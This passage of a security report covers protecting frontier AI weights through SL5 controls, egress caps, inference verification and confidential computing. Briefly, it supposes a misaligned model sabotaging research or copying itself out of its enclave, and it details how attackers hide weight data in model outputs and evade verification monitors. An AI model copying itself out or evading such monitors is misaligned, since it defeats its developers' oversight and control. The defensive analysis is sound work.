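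The rules affect offices as well as data centers. If the hypothetical developer's researchers connect to the SL5 network from San Francisco, their office must be a Red Zone too. Only people at the highest of the draft's five staff sensitivity levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The developer would have to vet many of its researchers to the highest level or escort them constantly.

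A company can use a subset of ICD 705, depending on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of know-how. For example, soundproofing protects researchers' conversations about a new training method but does little to protect the weights, which are too large to leak through speech. The draft doesn't list which rules belong to which subset, so the company has to work this out with its architects.

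Thiergart and colleagues also adapted the directive for private companies. Covered models and related secrets replace classified information, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearances. The government accredits SCIFs, but here the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. That official's employer has paid for the building and wants to start using it. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. An outside inspector with experience of government facilities would be a sensible addition.

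### Drafting an entry

The link between two sites of an SL5 network is a good example for illustrating how to write an overlay entry, because the draft contains every step of the process.

1. **State the threat.** A state taps the cable between the sites and knows of a secret flaw in one manufacturer's encryption devices.
2. **Find the nearest control.** SC-8(1) requires encryption during transmission, but a single device would satisfy it. SC-29, "Heterogeneity", requires diverse technologies for components that the organization chooses, which is closer to what the link needs.
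3. **Fill in the blank.** For SC-29, the draft specifies the network encryptors at facility boundaries, with at least two from different suppliers on each connection.
4. **Write the guidance.** The two devices must be in series, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the other. "Different suppliers" means different manufacturers, which prevents a company from buying the same device from two resellers. Under SC-8(1), the draft adds that the devices need validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules.
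5. **Record the open question.** Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several encryptors in series can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state. They also ask whether companies need encryptors certified by the NSA for classified information, which only the government and its contractors can get.

The last step prevents a common mistake in control spreadsheets. Without it, an assessor could confirm that both encryptors work and mark the link as secure against OC5, even though the SL5 draft standard leaves that uncertain.

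The draft requires encrypted physical media for large transfers, with "appropriate physical safeguards", but it has no entry from SP 800-53's media protection family. The hypothetical developer, which plans for OC4, could write its own entry by following the same steps.

| Step | The developer's entry for moving weights between sites |
|---|---|
| Threat | An OC4 operation bribes a courier, or secretly copies the drive on the way |
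| Nearest control | MP-5, media transport, which requires an organization to protect and track chosen media outside controlled areas |
| Value | Every drive that holds weights or checkpoints, with encryption and a tamper-evident case |
| Guidance | Two couriers stay with the drive. The sending site releases the key only after the receiving site confirms that the case is intact. The receiving site then loads the weights, wipes the drive and records both steps |
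| Open question | Whether the case would reveal an attempt by a state's specialists to open it |

SP 800-53 leaves this value unset, and the developer can supply it. Answering the open question requires a test that is missing, because no one can tell from a checklist whether skilled intruders would leave a mark on the case. The developer could hire specialists to try to open a case.

### What version 0.1 leaves open

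A company would need more than the 43 entries to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to also need most controls from existing high-security baselines. The 10 families with no entries include audit logging and incident response, which any serious defense needs.

The finished overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for cloud services that handle secret information. An earlier *SL5 Control Catalog* describes that level as a combination of FedRAMP High, the control selection for US national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and additions called FedRAMP+. The Task Force has not yet published a detailed mapping from Impact Level 6 to SL5, so a company can see what the draft adds but not the full list of controls it would have to implement.

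The draft also has no measures specifically for misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as an insider threat, and they argue that the defenses largely overlap with those against states. An egress limit works against both, but soundproof walls and background checks do nothing to stop a model already running inside the enclave, so future versions will need measures beyond those that overlap.

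An assessor would also need some of the wording clarified. One entry calls weight enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but its guidance allows code to enter them and other systems to send them requests. Read literally, the rule on hardened conduits could require a conduit all the way to the San Francisco office, since answers from the model would leave the enclave's Red Zone.

The table sorts six of the draft's open questions by the kind of gap they represent.

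| Open question | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| How much data may leave an enclave in a given time | Unset value |
| Whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building | Unset value |
| Whether AI chips with the required security features will be available in time | Missing means |
| Whether any method can reliably detect data designed to attack a model | Missing means and missing test |
| Whether private vetting is sufficient without government help | Missing means |
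| Whether a company's accreditation of its own building provides real assurance | Missing test |

None of the six is a missing requirement. Better drafting could settle the first two, but the others depend on chip manufacturers, researchers or the government. A company should start on those four early, because it can't resolve them by editing its own policies.

The web edition has a later date, June 4, 2026, but it is still version 0.1, according to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* has the same questions as the March draft.

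### Cost and competing designs

The draft contains no cost estimate, which makes it hard to budget for. Shielded buildings and extra staff are expensive, but lost research time could cost a frontier developer more. The MATS research training program's page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies and measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. The results would be much better evidence than the current draft of whether a company could work this way. The Task Force also plans to work on cheaper designs and the next version of the standard.

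RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower SL5 design for a facility that only runs finished models. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system, data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND believes such facilities can be built today with proven technologies, although it considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

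RAND achieves this by giving up flexibility. Its facility has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers, who constantly need to run new code, would find it nearly unusable. If RAND is right, the hardest part of SL5 is protecting weights while people are still doing research on them, which is the problem the Task Force chose to tackle. RAND's design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype, and neither approach has yet been proven in operation.

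*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies a systems engineering method to an AI data center that faces a state attacker. The method starts with the company's goals and the losses it can't accept, whereas security work usually starts with threats and technical controls. The paper classes the usual approach as tactics, more suited to assessing a design than to creating one.

For the hypothetical developer, the unacceptable loss is an outsider obtaining a complete copy of the weights. If the developer starts from that loss, it might ask whether it needs several inference sites at all before choosing controls for each of them. A control catalogue is unlikely to prompt that question. The SL5 draft partly avoids this problem by setting out an architecture before listing any controls, but a reader who goes straight to the 43 entries could miss the reasoning behind them.

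Software may need more attention too. IFP, which proposes government-supported work towards SL5, points out that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code and that software flaws cause a large share of intrusions. The draft's architecture covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains, but has no separate part for software. Its rule on signed code helps, but a signed program can still contain a flaw that an OC5 attacker can exploit.

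A company that wants a fuller list of controls now can use one written for a lower level of protection. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. It addresses 31 methods of attack, and RAND designed it to be implemented within 6 to 12 months. It has six times as many controls as the SL5 draft, but the two counts are not comparable because the draft lists only long-lead additions to other baselines.

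Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, is a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. It is voluntary for private companies, and the comment period ended on September 25, 2026. Mondaq notes that NIST publications often end up in contracts and regulations, so this one may eventually matter more than its status suggests. NIST (2026) also scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay and RAND's SL3 standard in the same session of a workshop on AI data centers.

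The hypothetical developer has chosen to defend against OC4, which falls between these two overlays. The developer could implement RAND's SL3 controls over the next year and use the SL5 draft to plan its next training site. Shielding, vestibules and a separate room for an enclave are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add later. The developer could decide how strictly to run the site closer to its opening date.

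## Limiting weight theft through model outputs

The hypothetical developer can keep its next training site almost closed to the outside world, but not the sites that serve its customers. An inference server holds the complete weights in usable form to compute responses, which it must then send out. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory makes them harder to read, but the server still needs an outbound connection for its responses.

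A model's responses can be used to steal its weights or copy its behavior. An attacker who has taken over an inference server can hide pieces of the weight file in the responses. A customer with an ordinary account can collect genuine responses and train another model to imitate them. Egress limits help against the attacker but hardly at all against the customer, so a mapping needs a separate row for each threat.

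### Imitation by customers

Training one model on the outputs of another, known as distillation, is a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Some companies also use it on their competitors' models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In one case, a network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

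OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a letter of February 12, 2026, it told a US House committee that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies and conclude that they have extracted billions of tokens from US models, including variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

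Anthropic could not precisely measure how much the three companies it accused had gained, but its head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The three companies had not replied to Fox News. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals.

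Attempts to recover the weights themselves through queries, which researchers call model extraction, have been much less successful. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier and a 2024 attack that recovered the final layer of a language model. On this evidence, a customer can obtain an imitation of a frontier model but not its weight file.

Egress limits don't stop distillation because it needs so little data. At 2 KB per response, 16 million responses come to 32 GB, which the hypothetical developer's inference sites send out in about 46 minutes. Even responses ten times as long would fit into eight hours of normal traffic. The responses are also genuine model outputs sent to accounts authorized to receive them. The developer's boundary has worked as designed, and the problem is who holds the accounts and what they do with the responses.

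Distillation is therefore mainly an abuse problem, and the remedies resemble those against fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists some of Anthropic's measures, including tools that detect suspicious traffic patterns and coordinated accounts, and stronger verification for high-risk accounts. The closest controls in SP 800-53 are AC-2(12), on monitoring accounts for unusual use, and IA-12, on checking users' identities. AC-2(12) leaves the organization to define what counts as unusual.

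Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) estimates from early evidence that newer methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The true reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognizes. Still, the estimate suggests that a developer can greatly reduce this harvesting without changing its network boundary.

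### How long a theft takes

An attacker who controls an inference server wants the weight file itself, and the time needed to send it out depends on three quantities:

**T = S / (f × B)**

S is the size of the weight file, B is the amount of data that leaves each day, and f is the share of that data the attacker can use. The attacker gets f × B per day, so stealing the whole file takes S / (f × B) days.

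The hypothetical developer has 1 TB of model weights and sends out 1,000 GB of data a day. An attacker who could use all the outgoing data would need one day to steal the weights. If the developer could reduce the usable share to 0.5 percent, the attacker could take only 5 GB a day and would need 200 days.

Brown and colleagues use a more detailed version of this formula, in which f depends on how many customer accounts the attacker controls and how much hidden data each response can carry. For a service like GPT-4, they roughly estimate that the attacker controls at most 0.2 percent of daily users and can use at most a tenth of each response for hidden data, which gives an f of 0.02 percent. At that rate, stealing the hypothetical developer's model would take almost 14 years. But the developer can't verify either estimate on its own service, so it should start from an f of 100 percent and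 lower it only for measures it can enforce and test.

The file size is not fixed either. Companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size by storing each weight less precisely. If a thief did the same with the developer's 1 TB file, 200 days would become 50. (If the 1 TB file is already the reduced version, the thief has less to gain.)

Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress the weights much further, to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their original size, because they can retrain the damaged model afterwards. The evidence comes mostly from small models. A model with 1.5 billion weights lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when compressed to about a fourteenth of its size. One with 7 billion weights lost 22 points at about a tenth, although it got much less retraining. For a model with 70 billion weights, Brown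 and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but didn't run full tests of its abilities. Hundredfold compression of a frontier model is therefore unproven, but sixteenfold is a sensible worst case for planning.

| Situation | Outflow per day | Usable share | Time for the full file | Time at a quarter of the size | Time at a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
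| Inference sites without protection | 1,000 GB | 100% | 1 day | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Inference sites with a reduced usable share | 1,000 GB | 0.5% | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| Training site with its present cap | 10 GB | 100% | 100 days | 25 days | 6 days |
| Site with a cap chosen for one year | 2.7 GB | 100% | 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |

The training site's cap appears less protective in this table than it did before, because a thief who compresses the file first may need only 25 days to extract it instead of 100.

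B also has to be the total across all sites that hold a copy of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Limiting each server separately would not reveal the total taken.

A long T is useful only if the defender is looking for the theft. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing it each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume a p of 0.1 percent, which gives a 200-day theft an 82 percent chance of success. If p is 1 percent, the chance falls to 13 percent. The model may also be out of date by the time a slow theft finishes, but a 200-day-old frontier model would still be worth a great deal to many buyers.

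### Where a hard cap works

RAND gives an OC4 operation about a year, so a developer might want a theft to take at least that long. The 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the developer would have to cap output at about 254 kbit/s. Its normal customer traffic averages about 93 Mbit/s, 365 times as much, so under the cap it could serve only about one in every 365 requests.

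The same cap would barely restrict a research network. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. If each of the developer's 2,000 employees received that much, together they would use about 2 percent of the allowance. Researchers who work with AI agents would need more, but they could receive 45 times as much before reaching the limit.

This is why the SL5 draft can rely on a hard cap. In their guidance for SC-7(10), Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that limits the data leaving a weight enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. They assume the models are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and warn that otherwise "alternative controls are required". This assumption fails at the hypothetical developer's inference sites, because each day's output is as large as the model.

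Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways to work within the cap. A company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses, or combine results before sending them out. The strongest model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models would carry out elsewhere. The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap or how often to run exfiltration tests, so a developer that adopts it still has to do the arithmetic above.

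A public service could reduce its outflow too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a defender who compresses responses can tighten the cap without sending customers any less. But even if compression made the developer's responses ten times smaller, they would still total 36 times the one-year cap. The paper also proposes a layered design in which the most capable model only answers narrow questions from a weaker gateway model, which writes the full response. This could reduce outflow far more, but customers would be reading the weaker model's text.

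Images and sound need separate treatment because they are so large. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day increases the data sent to a user about 50-fold, and that adding half an hour of speech increases it about 1,000-fold. They suggest separating the language model's servers from the machines that send out images and audio. The developer should then limit the data leaving the servers that hold the language model's weights. A limit at the building's internet connection would have to be high enough to let the images and audio through, which would leave a thief plenty of room to send out weights.

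Anthropic, which runs a large public service, uses egress limits. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite the company's May 2025 announcement of its ASL-3 protections. They don't give a figure for the limit, so readers can't use their account to calculate how long a theft would take. The example is evidence that a company with a large public service can operate an egress limit, but not that the limit would protect against a particular attacker.

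### Checking the responses

A public service that can't reduce B much has to reduce f. In a paper first posted in November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this through inference verification, re-running some of the server's responses to check that the model produced them.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then uses a random number to choose one. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in a response has to change some of those tokens, which the second server can detect.

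The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway outside the inference server records every prompt and response, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server selects a random sample of these records and re-runs them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification server scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

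Verifying a response takes much less compute than generating it, because the second server already has the full text and can check every token in one pass instead of producing them one at a time. The sample of responses to verify can also be small. If 1 percent of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

However, honest servers don't always produce the same output, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the chosen token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The responses all continued with the same token at about 95 percent of the points where they could have diverged. The figure was 99.8 percent for a small Llama model on a server the researchers controlled.

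An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use only this remaining variation, so the developer can calculate an upper limit on the theft. The attacker's choice of token carries no information if the check would accept only one token, at most one bit if it would accept two, and at most three bits if it would accept eight. The sum of these maximums over all tokens is the upper limit, whatever method the attacker uses. Without the check, the attacker could choose from the whole vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

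Rinberg and colleagues also prove tighter limits for systems in which the recipient of the stolen data doesn't know the seed and the attacker has little opportunity to search for convenient random numbers. These proofs simplify the variation between honest servers. The researchers caution that an attacker might be able to choose prompts that produce more variation than their tests found.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report a usable share below 0.5 percent. They apply that share to a 1 TB model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day and conclude that a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure is correct only if the unit is gigabytes.

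The false-positive rate, meaning the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly classes as dangerous, is less certain. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10^-2, or 1 percent, while its introduction gives 10^-2 percent, or 0.01 percent. The paper's tables don't show which is correct. At 1 percent, an honest response of 500 tokens would contain about five false flags, while at 0.01 percent only about one such response in 20 would contain any.

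The upper limit on theft also depends on several trust assumptions. The table lists these assumptions and the ways Rinberg and colleagues suggest to support them.

| Assumption | How a developer could support it |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs honest code | Simple code on separate machines, under a separate team |
| The log is complete and nobody can change it | Cryptographic hashes of each record, with copies on several systems |
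| The attacker can't predict which responses the server will check | Random selection inside a protected environment |
| The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself | A very low egress limit, since it only needs to send out its verdicts |
| The attacker can't influence the seed | A trusted random number generator and a limit on retries |
| The responses are the only way out | No other connections, and no information in the timing of responses |

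The verification server also holds a full copy of the weights, so the developer has to include it in its inventory. It is easier to protect than an inference server because it serves no customers and can run slowly. But an attacker who controls both servers can make every theft look like normal output. A developer that plans for OC4 would lose much of the benefit of verification if the same administrators controlled both.

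The tests also didn't cover speculative decoding, a technique many commercial services use, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues explain how to extend verification to this technique, but some versions of it would let an attacker hide more data in the outputs. All the models tested were far smaller than the hypothetical developer's.

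### When to raise an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On each of four models, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of simulated runs of 250 honest responses. It also failed to detect one of the two kinds of attack they simulated.

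The false alarms are not surprising, because 250 responses from one of the models contained about 70,000 tokens, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about seven false flags. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the simple alarm rule than against verification as a whole.

In an October 2026 paper, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose combining evidence from many responses. In simplified form, the monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each response. The score rises when a response differs from its re-run in a way that is rare in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays the same. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The paper proves that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. A security team can therefore check the score after every response without pushing the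 chance of a false alarm above that limit.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed thefts. In the simulations, the monitor never raised a false alarm, and it detected one kind of attack on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 responses. Its success against a stealthier attack depended on the model and on how quickly the attacker sent data. On one model, it detected none of those attacks within 250 responses.

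The guarantee also assumes that the developer calibrated the monitor on an uncompromised server, and that the model, equipment, software and mix of prompts haven't changed since. A commercial service changes these often, so the monitor would need regular recalibration. If an attacker already controlled the server during calibration, the monitor would treat the attacker's traffic as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also point out that slow leaks can still reveal small secrets. At 5 GB a day, which is 0.5 percent of the developer's traffic, an attacker could extract a 32-byte key to an encrypted backup of the weights in less than a millisecond. Egress limits and verification therefore can't replace hardware that uses keys without revealing them.

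If detection fails, a watermark can help the developer find out where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit mark to one layer of a model, which is enough to record the time and place of origin. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The developer could mark each site's copy differently, but would then need to sign each copy separately because the marks change the files' hashes.

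### Values and guidance for SC-7(10)

SC-7(10) officially leaves only the frequency of exfiltration tests to be filled in, so most of these results have to go into the guidance. The table extends the hypothetical developer's earlier entry to its inference sites and its next training site.

| Part of the entry | The developer's text |
|---|---|
| Test frequency (the official blank) | Every month, and after any change to the network, the serving software or the model |
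| Information covered | Final weights and checkpoints. Encryption keys stay in hardware that can't export them |
| Existing training site | At most 10 GB of outgoing data a day |
| Enclave at the next training site | At most 0.68 GB a day, enforced by hardware |
| Inference sites, outflow | At most 1,100 GB a day in total. Every outgoing message must answer a logged request |
| Inference sites, usable share | At most 0.5 percent, as measured on the developer's own model and equipment |
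| Verification sample | 12,500 responses a day from each site, chosen at random |
| Alarm | Evidence combined over many responses, with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Recalibration after every change to the model, equipment or software |
| Failure | A site stops sending responses if logging fails, or if verification has been down for an hour |
| Test method | Testers try to send a dummy file through every connection, and then through the responses of a test server that they control |

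The cap for the new enclave is about 63 kbit/s. At that rate, sending out the weight file would take a year even if it were compressed to a quarter of its size. The developer can set the cap this low because it hasn't built the site yet and can design the research systems to work within it. At the existing training site, the security team should plan to find and stop a theft within 25 days, or within 6 days in the worst case.

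The inference sites' output limit leaves 10 percent spare capacity for busy days, which alone would let a thief take the full file in 10 days. Once every message must answer a request and may be verified, the thief can use only 0.5 percent of both normal traffic and the spare capacity. The full theft would then take 182 days.

The sample size comes from a calculation by Rinberg and colleagues. If 1 percent of a site's responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 responses has a 99 percent chance of including at least 100 of them, which gives the monitor many chances to detect the hidden data. At 2 KB per response, the developer sends about 500 million responses a day, so checking this many at each site would cost the developer very little.

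The one-hour limit on unchecked traffic is strict because, without verification, the usable share could return to 100 percent, and a file reduced to a quarter of its size could leave in six hours. The developer therefore needs someone on duty at all times who can disconnect a site without first asking the product team.

Most of this entry fills in unset values, since NIST's discussion of SC-7(10) already recommends analyzing traffic and looking for hidden data. The exception is the 0.5 percent, which comes from tests on much smaller models in the paper that proposed the method. No standard has a procedure for measuring it on a frontier model against an OC4 attacker. Until one exists, the developer should treat the number as a placeholder for a missing test and recalculate T from the best result its own testers achieve.

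## Securing AI chips and training clusters

Egress limits slow a thief who can already read the weights. Hardware protection is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the server. SP 800-53 has controls for nearly all of this, but a developer can write all the requirements correctly and still find no chip that satisfies them against a state attacker.

### Where the weights are unencrypted

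When the hypothetical developer starts its model on an inference server, the weights arrive from storage as an encrypted file. The host, the server's ordinary processor, decrypts them in its memory and passes them to the accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations. These are usually graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA is the main supplier. A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so each holds part of the weights and exchanges results with the others. In training, the accelerators also exchange updates to the weights, and checkpoints travel back to storage along the same path.

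Confidential computing, or encryption in use, protects part of this path. The host creates a trusted execution environment, an area that the server's operating system and administrators can't read, and extends it to the accelerators.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the developer encrypts them | The same |
| Host memory | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
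| Link from host to accelerator | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, but closed to unauthorized programs |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted | Depends on the generation of chip |
| Accelerator's compute cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |

The accelerator controls who may read its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is therefore right to count weights in GPU memory as protected, even though, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, they are stored there as plaintext. The accelerator reads the weights constantly, and *CloakLM* considers the overhead of decrypting them each time prohibitive. A mapping that uses the term "encrypted in use" should therefore specify which parts of the weights' path are encrypted.

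### From power-on to the decryption key

A server has to prove that it is in a protected state before it receives the key to the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe most of the process:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the GPU. This key is part of the hardware root of trust, the component that every later check relies on.
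2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a protected computer within the computer, which agrees on a key with the GPU to encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The host processor and the GPU each sign a report of their identity, settings and software. A verification service compares the reports with known good values. This step is attestation.
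5. If the reports match, the developer's key service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which can then load the weights.

Attestation shows which software the server loaded, but not whether that software has flaws. A server could pass every check and still run a serving program that an attacker can take over.

### Eight controls and the missing means

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues spread these protections over eight SP 800-53 controls. The draft is meant for defending against OC5 attackers, a class above the one the hypothetical developer chose to defend against, but it is a good list of security requirements for a chip.

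| Control | What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators | What NVIDIA's chips offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7(9), boot process | Check firmware at start-up and record the result | Secure boot with a hardware root of trust | None apparent |
| SI-7(10), boot firmware | Reject firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed | The same | None apparent |
| SC-28(3), key storage | Keep keys where the host can't reach them | An identity key that never leaves the chip | None apparent |
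| IA-3, device identification | Prove identity and software remotely, and authenticate other accelerators directly | Attestation that also relies on the host processor | Missing means |
| SC-49, hardware separation | Shut out the host under the accelerator's own control | Isolation that depends on the host processor | Missing means |
| SC-8(1), encrypted transmission | Encrypt every link between chips | Encrypted links within a server or rack | Missing means beyond that group |
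| SI-7(15), code authentication | Run only signed code, down to single operations | Signature checks on firmware | Missing means |
| SR-9, tamper protection | Resist or detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Protection against "basic" physical attacks only | Missing means and missing test |

No row in the table lists a missing requirement. The draft fills in most of the blanks, for example by naming accelerators in weight enclaves as the devices that IA-3 covers. A developer that adopts these entries will have a complete specification but can't yet buy a chip that meets all of it.

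Code authentication is vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send results to the host. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. The draft mentions two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of operations, and the host processor does not need to be trusted. Alternatively, a developer can combine operations into larger units and verify that no sequence of those units leaks data. It is not yet known whether either remedy would work for ordinary training and research.

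Outsiders also have trouble testing NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from "fragmented and incomplete information". Only one component was open source, and the researchers had to speculate about some of the others. An assessor can confirm that attestation succeeds on a particular server, but has much less evidence for judging whether the design would withstand an OC4 operation.

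### What each generation protects

NVIDIA's Hopper chips support confidential computing across eight GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that the links between those GPUs remain unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, the newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors and encrypts every connection among them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and nine other cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

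A chip's software may not yet support everything in its specification. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper of August 2025 describes the eight-GPU mode for Blackwell, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list only a single-GPU mode for the Blackwell B200. NVIDIA has since announced support for eight GPUs. A mapping should therefore record the software release as well as the chip.

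Hopper and Blackwell also need a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, so the developer has to trust two manufacturers. A flaw in the host can undo the GPU's protection.

Confidential computing slows inference modestly. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, turning it on reduced the output of a model with 397 billion weights by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent. The article advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings tested reached that figure, and the average was about 96 percent. The hypothetical developer, with its 50 inference servers, would need about two more to make up for the average loss and four more in the worst case. These are NVIDIA's own results, and they don't cover training, in which accelerators exchange far more data.

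### Physical attacks

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, on the host processors that this protection depends on. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory modules and observed the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, so patterns in the traffic reveal secrets. From Intel machines that passed every official check, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. They could then run AI workloads without protection while presenting a valid NVIDIA attestation from another computer.

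The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. Two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

Intel and AMD both consider attacks of this kind out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the result, because its stated goals include preventing devices inserted into memory connections from leaking data, and it excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, that goal depends on host processors whose makers don't promise this protection. The published attacks used Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether the NVIDIA-designed host processors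 in Vera Rubin have the same weakness.

Guarding the data center only partly protects the weights. An attacker can buy an eligible server, extract its signing key, and use forged attestation reports to request the weights' decryption key from the developer's key service. With that key and a stolen copy of the encrypted file, the attacker could decrypt the weights without ever entering the data center.

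The key service can block this route by checking which machine sent the request. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organization running a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The key service compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report, which takes a few milliseconds. A forged report still carries the identifier of the attacker's own processor, so the check fails. Intel offers a similar mechanism for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers. The hypothetical developer should add a list of certified identifiers to its IA-3 entry and include the GPUs, since Chuang and colleagues also borrowed a GPU's attestation.

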